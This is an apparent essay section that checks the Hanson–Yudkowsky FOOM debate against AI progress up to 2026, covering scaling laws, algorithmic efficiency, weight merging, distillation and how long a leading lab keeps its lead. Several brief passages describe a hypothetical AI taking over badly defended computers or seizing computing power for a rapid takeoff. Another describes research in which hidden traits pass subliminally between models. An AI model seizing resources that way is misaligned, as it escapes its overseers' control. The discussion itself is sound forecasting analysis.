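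The early history of deep learning shows how hard it is to count insights. For a long time, researchers could not train neural networks with many layers. During training, a correction signal passes back through the layers one at a time, and each layer multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is one half, twenty layers reduce the signal to about a millionth, and the early layers learn almost nothing. If the factor is well above one, the signal grows uncontrollably. In his published conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky credited Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov with a breakthrough. In about 2006, they proposed training the layers one after another first, so that the full network would start from sensible weights.

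Yudkowsky treated this as a turning point. He recalled that Netflix had offered a million dollars for better predictions of its users' film ratings, and that neural networks were not prominent among the solutions. Ngo was unsure, because neural networks seemed to him to have improved fairly continuously for decades. Yudkowsky was unimpressed by smooth curves drawn afterwards, unless somebody had used the same curve at the time to predict what AI would be able to do.

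If Yudkowsky is right about 2006, the episode supports his belief that single insights can matter a great deal. But this insight was a practical fix, not much like Pearl's, and researchers later replaced it with simpler fixes, such as changing the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input, which takes about one line of code. Many of the most valuable ideas in deep learning have been practical fixes that people found to work, often before anyone could fully explain why. Yudkowsky may have been roughly right about how many large ideas AI would need, but he expected them to involve deeper understanding than the field turned out to need.

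### From GPT-3 to the systems of 2026

People can disagree about how many insights the same advance took. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in an interview that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things rather than a few big ones. 1a3orn cites the remark as support for Hanson because it matches their own impression of progress in machine learning.

A reader of the post disagreed, arguing that the transformer was a very simple idea and that GPT-4 was mainly a larger GPT-3, with a lot of engineering to make it run on more chips. In the reader's view, the first system to reach a new level often contains many clumsy fixes that later developers remove. The reader expected somebody to match GPT-4 within two or three years, using extremely simple code and at most two new ideas beyond GPT-3.

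Open-weight models have since matched GPT-4, and some of them use networks laid out much like GPT-3's, so the reader was largely right about the design. But the models' developers also put a great deal of work into filtering the training text, choosing its mixture and keeping thousands of chips running, and none of that is visible in the network's layout. 1a3orn replied to the reader that many people in many places may make the improvements, as Hanson expected, and the resulting AI may still have an elegant design, as Yudkowsky expected.

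Reasoning models are a better candidate for a large insight. In 2021 Yudkowsky doubted that "Stack More Layers alone", that is, larger versions of GPT-3, would lead to general AI. One of his reasons, given in his exchange with Ngo, was that nobody could run GPT-3 at a greater search depth, as DeepMind could with its game-playing program MuZero. Reasoning models have a similar control, since users can let them work longer on a hard problem and often get better results. Developers added this ability mostly by changing how they trained the network, and left the network itself much the same. Yudkowsky was right that something was missing, and one fairly simple idea supplied a good part of it. Several firms were soon selling reasoning models, so the idea did not stay with one team.

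By 2026 developers also run many copies of a model as a team of agents. One copy may divide up a job, others work on the parts, and another checks the results. Yudkowsky had argued at Jane Street that six billion people are not six billion times as smart as one person, because they can only talk to each other. He said an AI could avoid this limit by growing internally (pp. 479–480 of Hanson and Yudkowsky). Agents in a team mostly exchange text and files, so they face some of the same limits as a group of people. Getting them to divide work without duplicating it and to catch each other's mistakes takes many small practical improvements. Hanson expected this kind of progress, although he did not expect all the workers to be copies of one network.

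## Better algorithms or more computing power

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much computing power AI would need. Yudkowsky expected software to matter far more than hardware. In a 2023 review, 1a3orn thought he was wrong and gave this error more weight than any other. Research since then has made the question harder to settle, mainly because some of the best ideas in AI help only those who have a lot of hardware.

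### What they said about hardware

Yudkowsky's boldest claim, in a December 2008 comment (pages 256–257 of Hanson and Yudkowsky), was that someone could build a mind roughly as formidable as a human one on an ordinary desktop computer of 2008, or maybe of 1996, and that a superintelligence could fit one into something smaller still. The roboticist Hans Moravec had calculated twenty years earlier that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the power of a human brain, but Yudkowsky suspected that a mind needs far less. He reasoned that evolution had not designed the brain very cleverly, and that neurons, which fire at most about a hundred times a second, must force it into wasteful methods. He called this a very rough estimate with "no real numbers behind it".

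In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected "returns on algorithms to dominate" during an intelligence explosion (p. 627). On the next page he allowed for an exception, in which a large agency runs its AI project on huge amounts of hardware from the beginning. He found this case hard to analyse but could not call it implausible. It is close to what happened, except that companies ran the projects instead of an agency.

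Hanson wrote less about hardware. In his 2011 summary he said that "AI successes come when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously" (p. 497) and that new architecture deserved little credit for recent successes.

### Why the answer matters for foom

A need for more chips should slow a foom down, but Yudkowsky argued that an AI could take over badly defended computers on the internet or rent more. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would take fifty years to make its planned improvements (pp. 261–264 of Hanson and Yudkowsky). Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would become five, and each later improvement would run on all the new machines. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until it goes critical.

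This route works only for an AI that starts small. Leading developers now train models on clusters of 100,000 chips or more. Ten thousand times that would be a billion chips, far more than anyone could rent or steal. Yudkowsky recognised on page 274 that an AI already using most of the available hardware could not foom just by adding more.

However, large clusters make a different kind of jump easier. If a developer with 100,000 chips finds a method that is ten times more efficient, the effect is like adding 900,000 chips. The need for hardware is therefore strong evidence against a foom in a basement, but weaker evidence against one in a data centre.

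### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from the resources used to train it. The programming podcast CoRecursive reproduces the best-known examples, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. They found that error falls as a power law in compute, in the amount of data and in the number of weights. Developers find the law for their own method by training several models of increasing size and fitting a curve:

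L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, the average of −log p over the text. C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can always guess the next word. The constants A and α come from the fit. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the remaining loss above E.

Actual results look much like this. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, a company that builds coding models, reports its models' loss on research papers they had not seen. As compute rose in roughly tenfold steps from 10^21 to 10^24 operations, the loss fell from 0.527 to 0.463, 0.407 and 0.383.

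In 2008 Yudkowsky said that with a stupid algorithm, increasing computing power by a few powers of ten would produce only a linear gain in performance. That is a fair description of scaling laws. He did not foresee how useful each gain would be, or that companies would pay for so many of them.

The growth in training compute began with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. 1a3orn argues in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* that the most important thing about AlexNet was that its makers wrote it to run on graphics cards, which let them train a much larger network within a week. Over the next eight years, the compute used in training runs doubled every six months, which multiplied it by about 65,000, and the largest models grew even faster.

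| Model | Year | Training compute (operations) | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | about 5 × 10^17 | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | about 3 × 10^23 | 600,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | 40 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | about 8 × 10^24 | 16 million |

OpenAI has not published how much computing power GPT-4 used, so the table uses outside estimates. The last row, for an open-weight Chinese model, is based on Magic's comparison of that model with Magic's own. Leading closed models have probably used several times as much computing power as GPT-4, but their developers keep the numbers private.

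### What a desktop of 2008 could do

Yudkowsky's desktop claim sounds very different depending on whether it concerns training a mind or running one. The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D the number of word pieces in the training text. For each word piece, each weight takes part in about two operations when the network makes its prediction, and about four more when the program works out how to change the weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion word pieces:

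6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 operations

A good desktop of 2008 could do perhaps 50 billion operations a second. At that speed, training GPT-3 would take about 200,000 years, even if the machine had enough memory to hold the weights.

Running a model takes only two operations per weight for each word piece. A small modern model with four billion weights, stored at half a byte each, fills 2 gigabytes. For each word piece, the desktop would need 0.16 seconds for the arithmetic and 0.2 seconds to read all the weights from memory at 10 gigabytes a second. It could therefore write about five word pieces a second, roughly as fast as people read. A reasoning model that wrote 10,000 word pieces before answering would take over half an hour to reach its answer.

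Some of Yudkowsky's defenders rely on this difference. A reader of 1a3orn's post argued that thinking takes little computing power, and that finding the right algorithm, including its weights, takes much more. Developers now search for it by brute force, but the result might still fit on a small machine. 1a3orn answered that the models people could run at home in 2023 were much worse than the large ones. They also could not learn in any lasting way. 1a3orn considered such learning a big part of intelligence and understood Yudkowsky's claim to include it.

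A model with a few billion weights can now beat GPT-3 on most tests, so the hardware needed for a given ability has been shrinking, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Nobody has run anything like a whole human mind on a 2008 desktop, but that does not refute his claim, which was about the best possible design. People learn to speak from well under a billion words, which suggests that much better learning methods exist.

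The desktop claim still gives little support to the idea that a small team in a basement could build the first such mind. Small models gained their abilities through very large training runs, and developers often distil these models from larger ones. The first team to build such a mind would need enough computing power to find it as well as to run it.

Training a model takes far more compute than running it, which also supports Yudkowsky's case. The compute used to train GPT-3 would be enough for it to write 900 billion word pieces. If the training took three months, the same chips could then run about 23,000 copies, each at the speed of our desktop. Whoever trains the first AI to match a human researcher would probably already have the hardware to run many copies of it, which makes fast progress after that point easier to imagine.

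### Measuring better algorithms

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much compute it saves:

efficiency gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

The gain from a better algorithm is measured by comparing how much computation the old and new methods need to reach the same performance. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 operations. From the scaling law for its 2025 methods, it calculates that those methods would have needed 10^26 operations to do as well, so the gain is a little over threefold. Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold gains per year inside AI companies, and he guesses that the companies calculate them this way.

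Some of these gains come from better training text and some from better models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the two for the years 2019 to 2025. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year, trained models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since they could not compare losses between models trained on different text. Better text had made training 12 times more efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times more efficient, which is nearly a doubling every year.

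This result favours Hanson, who had cited Norvig's view that large amounts of data beat elegant theories. Collecting and filtering text is closer to what Hanson called content than to Yudkowsky's deep insights. But the largest of these training runs used about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's compute, and Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for big models, which can absorb a lot of poor text. They also don't think 3.7 captures the full value of the work on models, because much of that work kept training from breaking down on larger clusters. This let developers use more compute but didn't reduce the amount they needed.

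The best recent example for Yudkowsky is Magic, a fairly small company that used better methods to do what a larger one had done with more hardware. It reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro, before any later training stages, with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly half a million dollars. The saving depends heavily on the comparison, and Magic's figures range from 15 to 127 times across four open-weight models and three kinds of text.

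### Ideas that work only at scale

Before the transformer, most language models used LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and keep a running memory. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares scaling laws for the two designs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At 2017 levels of compute, the gap was about 77-fold. Later refinements of the transformer, and a better rule for adjusting the weights, reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every size.

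A small difference in the exponents is enough to cause this. Suppose the loss above E falls as C^(−a) with the old design and as C^(−b) with the new one, and b is larger. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the old design's compute gives:

efficiency gain = constant × C^(b/a − 1)

With invented exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, the gain grows as C^0.2, so it becomes four times larger whenever compute rises a thousandfold.

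It is then unclear how to divide the credit between algorithms and compute. Davidson illustrates this with invented figures for mixture of experts, a design in which each word piece passes through only part of the network. He supposes that it makes training 1.1 times more efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times more efficient at 10^25. If what the old design achieves with 10^20 operations counts as one unit, the new design alone raises the total to 1.1 units, the extra compute alone raises it to 100,000, and both together raise it to 400,000. The last 300,000 units depend almost entirely on having both.

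Hanson and Yudkowsky could therefore each find support in the transformer. It might have seemed a small improvement if tested on the computers of 2008, but a leading laboratory today would need far more chips to get the same results without it.

Ideas of this kind also weaken the argument that software can improve overnight. During a rapid burst of self-improvement, the number of chips would stay almost fixed, so the developer would miss the part of each gain that comes from scaling up afterwards. Davidson corrects for this by asking how well 2026 methods would do with only 2025 levels of compute. In his example, the gain falls from a little over 3 to 2.5. He thinks the correction is small because companies probably compare their methods every few months, and compute doesn't grow much between comparisons. A figure covering a decade would need a much larger correction.

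Hardware also limits how fast researchers can find new methods, because they need compute to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which research labour and compute for experiments matter equally. In this model, if the chips stay the same, labour must increase fourfold to double the rate of new methods. Even so, progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed over the year to October 2026, and most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as evidence against the strictest view of the hardware limit, though he thinks a shortage of compute could still slow progress later.

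### Sending chips or papers back to 2008

A reader of 1a3orn's post imagined sending a large number of H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chips of 2023, back to 2008. The reader thought people might have invented transformers a little faster and more cheaply. If people had received the research papers instead, the reader thought they would have got pretty far with the hardware they had, and would have bought or built more once they knew what to run on it.

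A thousand H100s could train GPT-3 in about nine days, but nobody given those chips in 2008 would have known to try. Researchers already had neural networks for recognising images, and AlexNet was largely a bigger version of those, so with the chips they would probably have started deep learning several years early. The transformer might have taken much longer. It appeared in 2017, five years after AlexNet, even though compute grew very quickly in between.

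With the papers alone, training GPT-3 would have taken the fastest supercomputer of 2008 about ten years. But the papers would also contain later improvements. If these cut the computation by Patel and Han's factor of 44, and the time traveller sends the better training text too, the 200,000 desktop-years fall to about 4,500. A company could have bought 4,500 desktops and run them for a year, though connecting them would have been difficult, and some of the savings might not carry over to a model of that size.

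On these figures the papers look more valuable than the chips, which supports Yudkowsky. But the comparison is not quite fair to hardware, because researchers learned much of what the papers contain by running experiments on later chips. Sending the papers back also sends back the results of that computing. The thought experiment shows how valuable the knowledge is to someone who already has it, but a team in a basement would still have to discover it. 1a3orn's point that algorithms had achieved almost nothing without large amounts of compute applies to that harder task.

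### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the best evidence so far on how quickly pretraining has improved. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI draw on intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a network to predict a very large body of text. He therefore wants developers to track how well their models predict text and to base shared safety standards on that measure. He released OpenAI's own figures as a first step.

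The measure is log-perplexity, the same average of −log p that appears in the scaling law (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI calculated it for 13 models since GPT-3.5, using code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the results. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next word piece rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by 17% a year afterwards.

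Scaling laws alone do not predict such a break. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss above E shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, so each fall should be slightly smaller than the last. For the loss to fall seven times as fast under the same law, the yearly growth factor has to be raised to the seventh power. If compute and efficiency together had been growing fourfold a year, they would have to start growing about 16,000-fold a year, which is not believable. If they had been growing only 1.5-fold, 17-fold would be enough.

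The arithmetic suggests that the earlier period was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on LessWrong, gw (2026) explains that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In early 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used computing power it could not exploit before. On this account, the recent gain came partly from better algorithms and partly from hardware, and much of it was catching up.

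Nobody outside OpenAI can say how large each part is. Its chart shows the date of each model but not the compute that went into it, so Raschka would like to see the same plot against compute. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into pieces after GPT-4, and longer pieces are harder to predict, so part of the slow period may be an effect of that change. The test text is a small sample of code, and a developer that put more code into its training mix would do better on it without improving as much elsewhere.

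Still, larger pretraining runs alone do not seem to explain the progress. OpenAI's models became much more capable between 2023 and 2025 while their pretraining loss hardly changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model. They had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which produces reasoning models by training them through scored practice. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not measure this stage at all. The decisive change was a new way of using compute, although reinforcement learning also needs a lot of it.

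Two broader measures of ability also do not show the recent acceleration. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could hide a break in the trend.

Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. If loss then fell quickly while the number of chips stayed about the same, that would be the most direct evidence yet for Yudkowsky's view that better algorithms bring larger gains than more computing power. Outsiders could recognise this only with the compute figures that OpenAI left out.

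## Passing what one AI has learned to another

A better algorithm or model puts a project far ahead only if rivals can't quickly acquire it too. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought AIs would struggle to trade what they had learned, and Hanson thought such trade would become easy. 1a3orn later judged Hanson the clear winner on this point, while Christiano sided with Yudkowsky. Each verdict has some basis, because developers routinely transfer some things between AI systems but hardly ever transfer others.

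### What each man expected

Yudkowsky argued that in the AI of his day, a programmer could get raw data, such as a database of chess games, but nobody bought ready-learned knowledge and plugged it into a new program (pp. 278–281 of Hanson and Yudkowsky). He expected this to continue because AI designs varied. Even two AIs with the same design, he thought, would have trouble sharing what they had learned. If each saw an apple, formed its own concept of it and built further ideas on that concept, their thoughts would be "written in a different language".

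He also suspected that sharing would get harder as AIs grew more sophisticated, before it eventually got easier. Meanwhile, cheap computing power would tempt each project to redo the learning itself from the raw data. He made an exception for AIs of a common design that their makers had deliberately built to trade within "their code-clade".

Hanson replied that almost every new technology starts in many styles and then converges on one (pp. 339–341). Some early cars, for example, ran on steam. As people learn what works and a popular design benefits from having many users, those who stick with an unusual standard tend to lose out. He expected the same in AI, and thought that loners starting from scratch would rarely beat groups that could pool their improvements.

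A small model shows why this matters for a takeoff. Suppose a leading firm's own work improves its AI by 10% a month and a follower's by 5%, and each firm also picks up a share s of the other's gains. The leader then improves by 10 + 5s percent a month and the follower by 5 + 10s, so the gap between them grows by roughly:

(10 − 5) × (1 − s) percent a month

If the firms share nothing, the leader's advantage grows about threefold in two years. If s is 0.8, it grows only about 1.2-fold, although both firms improve faster than either does without sharing, at 14% and 13% a month. Easy sharing therefore makes growth both faster and less local, as Hanson forecast.

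### One design for most of AI

Hanson was right that AI designs would converge. Most leading AI systems now use the transformer, which turns each word piece into a list of numbers and passes it through many similar layers. In each layer, the network computes three more lists for every word piece: a query, a key and a value. It compares a word piece's query with the keys of earlier word pieces, then mixes in their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. In "the cat slept because it was tired", the query for "it" may match the key for "cat", so the layer adds information about the cat to "it". The same layers can process a picture if software first cuts it into small squares and treats them like words.

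1a3orn pointed out that because so many systems share the transformer design, a real improvement to it would help with speech, text and images alike. Yudkowsky had written that if AI projects kept their incompatible designs, any self-improvements would "definitely stay put, not spread" (p. 281). The projects did not keep those designs, and new methods have spread from team to team.

Sharing a design is not enough for two networks to exchange what they have learned, because that knowledge is stored in their weights. Developers can transfer it in several ways, each of which fails under different conditions.

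### Copying and fine-tuning

The most complete way to pass on what an AI has learned is to copy its weights. GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer in under five minutes. But the recipient needs the owner's consent or has to steal the file, and gets a whole separate model. There is no simple way to extract one skill from the file and add it to another network.

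Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on narrower material, lets many teams build on one expensive pretraining run. For example, *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained the open-weight model Nemotron-3-Nano directly on letter counting, and the model reached 80.9% accuracy after two passes through the data.

Teams can also share only their changes to a model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains two thin tables of numbers, whose product is added to those weights. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million in all, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. But the adapter's corrections are specific to one base model, and adding them to an unrelated network would only damage it.

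Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's other abilities. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes three separate rounds of scored practice, each starting from the same model and covering a different domain. Long practice in a single domain made a model noticeably worse on general tests, so none of the three resulting models could serve as the finished product. The developers solved this by blending the weights of all three.

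### Averaging weights

The simplest way to blend fine-tuned models is task arithmetic, which adds up what each round of fine-tuning changed:

merged weights = base weights + k × (sum of the changes)

The constant k scales the changes. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested this method and five newer ones on models that different people had fine-tuned for their own purposes. For each of four base models, the study drew on 12 public fine-tuned versions, merged between two and 12 of them at a time, and scored the results on 16 benchmarks. Only task arithmetic reliably beat both the base model and the best single version, and the gain was generally under 1%. So merging added little even to models that shared a base, when they had not been fine-tuned with merging in mind.

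Plain averaging usually fails between networks that started from different random weights, even if their layouts are identical, because matching neurons can end up in different positions. For example, suppose network A has two neurons. The first reads x and adds it to the output, and the second reads y and subtracts it, so for positive inputs the output is x − y. Network B computes the same thing with its neurons in the opposite order. If we average the two networks, each neuron reads half of x and half of y, and its effect on the output is the average of +1 and −1, so the averaged network always outputs zero. A real layer with 1,000 neurons has about 4 × 10^2567 possible orders, and two training runs will almost never settle on the same one.

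Researchers can sometimes undo the scrambling first. In a transformer they can reorder neurons and rotate the internal lists of numbers without changing what the network does. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, looked for the rearrangement that best lined up one network with another. They measured success by the barrier, which for an equal blend is:

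barrier = error of the averaged network − average error of the two originals

They were the first to blend the weights of independently trained GPT-2 models with little or no increase in loss, and they did the same for transformers that process images. Reordering neurons alone had often not been enough to achieve this.

This result is striking, but a barrier of zero means only that the merged network is no worse than the networks it was made from. A reader of 1a3orn's post had proposed a harder test, in which one network learns fact X but never sees Y, and another learns Y but never sees X. The reader doubted that anyone could easily combine the two facts in one network. For large language models, weight averaging still mostly depends on the models sharing a pretrained starting point. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this perhaps the most critical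 condition for success.

### Joining two networks

Two models can also work together without changing their weights. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) connected pairs of language models through the keys and values that a transformer stores as it reads. Both models read the same question. A small network, the fuser, then converts the first model's keys and values into a form that suits the second and adds them to the second model's own. A learned switch for each layer controls whether the addition is made. The researchers trained only the fuser, on 500,000 general examples.

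The joined pairs scored 6.4 to 14.2% higher on average than the individual models. Compared with pairs in which the first model wrote out its analysis for the second to read, they scored about 3 to 5% higher and answered about two and a half times as fast. Some pairs combined models from different families, such as Qwen and Llama, so the two models did not need a common origin.

The experiment also gives evidence on how similar separately trained networks are internally. Before conversion, the stored numbers of two Qwen models of different sizes lay far apart. A three-layer network was enough to move one model's numbers into the region the other used, though they filled only part of it. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier comparisons in a similar way, reporting that separately trained models have broadly comparable features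 but that matching them layer by layer does not work.

Yudkowsky's metaphor therefore holds up better than the conclusion he drew from it. The models do use different internal languages, but a fairly small network can learn to translate between them. The fuser learns from two models reading the same text, much as Yudkowsky had suggested. He wrote that two AIs that saw the same apple at the same time could tell that they had the same concept in mind and build a common language from there (p. 278).

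Joining models has practical limits that matter for competition between firms. Each fuser carries information one way between two models, so ten models would need 90 fusers to all send to each other. Both owners have to expose their models' internal numbers. The receiving model also keeps none of what it gained once the fuser is removed.

### Distillation and hidden traits

Distillation leaves lasting changes and doesn't need access to the teacher's weights. In its simplest form, the teacher model writes answers and the student trains on them as ordinary text. In a richer form, the student trains on the probabilities the teacher gave each possible word, such as 60% for one and 30% for another, instead of only the word the teacher picked. The experiments in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) got more consistent results from the richer form, with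 less training. But a rival can use the richer form only if the teacher's owner reveals the probabilities. Models from different families also split text differently, so the researchers could compare them only on the word pieces that both vocabularies shared.

Text can pass what one AI has learned to almost any other because both can read it. A commenter on 1a3orn's post noted in 2023 that hobbyists were already moving skills and knowledge from GPT-4 into versions of Meta's Llama by training them on text that GPT-4 had written. Distillation also passes the test with facts X and Y, because the first model can write X down and the second can train on it.

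Some of what a model learns, however, passes through text only to related models. *Beyond Owls* describes a teacher model trained to count letters and then asked to answer ordinary instructions. A student that started as a copy of the same base model got better at counting letters after training on those answers. A control student, trained on answers from a model without the letter-counting training, stayed at 26.6% accuracy.

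Researchers call this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student model trained only on the numbers sometimes came to favour cats too. The usual explanation is that if a student has the same starting weights as its teacher, learning to imitate any of the teacher's outputs makes it more like the teacher overall. The same corrections move a student in unrelated directions if its starting weights are different.

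Tang and colleagues tested how much the common origin matters, using small models whose training histories they knew exactly. They gave teachers a favourite animal, trained students on the teachers' number lists, and counted how often a student was more likely than every control student to name that animal. By chance, this would rarely happen in more than about 5% of runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
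|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The trait sometimes passed between unrelated models, so a common origin is not strictly necessary, but without one the effect was usually tiny. The strength of the effect also depends on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on about 25,800 number lists generated by a teacher that favoured cats. A student whose weights could all change named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while one restricted to the smallest possible adapter did so 87% of the time. A failed transfer may therefore reflect the training settings more than the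 models.

Part of what a network learns seems to be encoded in a form that mainly related networks can pick up, which fits Yudkowsky's exception for a code-clade well. This limit matters less for competition between firms, because most of what a rival wants, such as facts, methods and worked solutions, can be put into words.

### Why the judges disagree

1a3orn sided with Hanson because developers often reuse parts of trained networks. They use the internal representations of one text or image model for many later tasks, adapt language models to handle pictures, and average the weights of image generators that share a base model. One reader was very surprised by this verdict and thought two language models could exchange almost nothing except by training on each other's outputs. Another replied that averaging weights also worked for language models, but agreed that the need for a shared starting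 point was a serious obstacle.

Christiano sided with Yudkowsky because developers reuse so little, and he thought the amount they throw away would surprise anyone who judged by common sense. One participant suggested that developers have little to gain from merging models, since the leading ones all learn from nearly the same text. Fu and colleagues' results count somewhat against this explanation. Their models often got different questions right even when their total scores were close, so each could have gained from the other. But these models were small, and the leading ones may overlap more.

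The verdicts treat three separate claims as one. The result is mixed on whether different systems can share learned content. Yudkowsky was right that raw weights don't transfer, and his remark about cheap computing describes laboratories that retrain from scratch. But he also said that most new AI applications would not import already-learned content unless conditions changed drastically (p. 279). Conditions did change, and a typical application now starts with a model that somebody else trained. His suspicion that sharing would get harder as AI systems became more sophisticated also looks wrong so far, because a model that reads well can learn from any other model's text.

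Hanson was clearly right that teams can share methods. A team can use a published idea without access to the weights of the model that first used it. Developers can keep methods secret, but the barrier Yudkowsky had in mind was incompatible designs.

The remaining claim, that anyone with the file can copy a finished model, was hardly in dispute. It should not count in Hanson's favor, because copying also helps a leader who keeps the file private.

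### A million private copies

In a 2008 comment, Yudkowsky distinguished between things that many can use at once and things that only one owner can hold (p. 17 of Hanson and Yudkowsky). Several projects can use the same good design unless patents prevent it, but an AI that seizes computing power can keep others from using it. A model's weights are like the design, because rivals get them as soon as the owner publishes them or a thief leaks them. The rivals still need chips to run the model, and one with 1,000 chips can run only a hundredth as many copies as an owner with 100,000.

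The owner of a trained model can run a great many copies of it. GPT-3 needs about 350 billion operations for each word piece. A million copies, each writing five word pieces a second, would need 1.75 × 10^18 operations a second, which about 4,400 H100 chips could supply at the speed they reach in training. A model that needed ten times as much arithmetic would take 44,000 chips, still less than half of a large training cluster. In practice, more chips would be needed, because they usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training. The copies would have the same blind spots, so a million of them would be worth less than a million different researchers.

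Copies of one model can also share what they learn more fully than rivals can. They start from the same weights, so their owner can combine the changes from separate training runs, as the developers of the three-domain model did, or train one copy on the work of all the others and replace the rest with it. Competitors can use only published methods and the text that the model's users can see, and they don't get that text if the owner keeps the model and its outputs inside the company. This advantage favours a local takeoff, and the convergence of designs that Hanson predicted does not remove it. Its size depends on how much better the private model is than those rivals can already copy or build, and on how long rivals take to catch up.

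## Whether the leading team keeps its lead

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether one AI project could get far ahead of all the others and stay there. By late 2026 several groups had measured how long other developers take to match the leading models, and most estimates were a few months. At the present pace of progress, that lead is far too small for a foom, though it might be enough if progress became many times faster.

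### What lets a winner pull ahead

On pages 12 to 14 of Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson imagines several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and lists fifteen factors that affect how much better the best product will be than the rest. The winner's lead is larger if the firms have unequal resources, if earlier wins help with later ones, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It is smaller if firms need parts from each other, use common standards, own shares in each other, or can find out what their rivals are doing.

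Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added several more. He cared most about how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own work. Hanson was not sure he understood this and saw no reason why earlier wins should help AIs more than they help human teams with good tools (p. 17).

Hanson noted that with more competitors, the best beats the second best by less but beats the average by more. If each firm's quality is a random draw from the same bell curve, the best of three firms is typically 0.85 standard deviations ahead of both the second best and the average. The best of ten is typically 0.54 ahead of the second best and 1.54 ahead of the average. Only a handful of companies can afford to train a leading AI model, so the leader should be somewhat further ahead of the second best than in a crowded industry.

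The table applies the factors that matter most for AI.

| Factor | AI in 2026 | Effect on a lead |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal resources | A few companies control most of the chips | Larger over followers, but not among the leaders |
| Earlier wins help later ones | A developer's best model helps to build the next | Larger |
| A few crucial choices | Some large ideas, such as training by scored practice, and very many small ones | Slightly larger |
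| Dependence on rivals | Google competes with Anthropic, but also supplies it with chips and owns part of it | Smaller |
| Leaks | Rivals learn from papers, departing staff and the text that models produce | Smaller |
| Shared standards | Nearly all developers use transformers | Smaller |
| Time before results count | Developers release new models every few months | Smaller, unless they stop releasing them |

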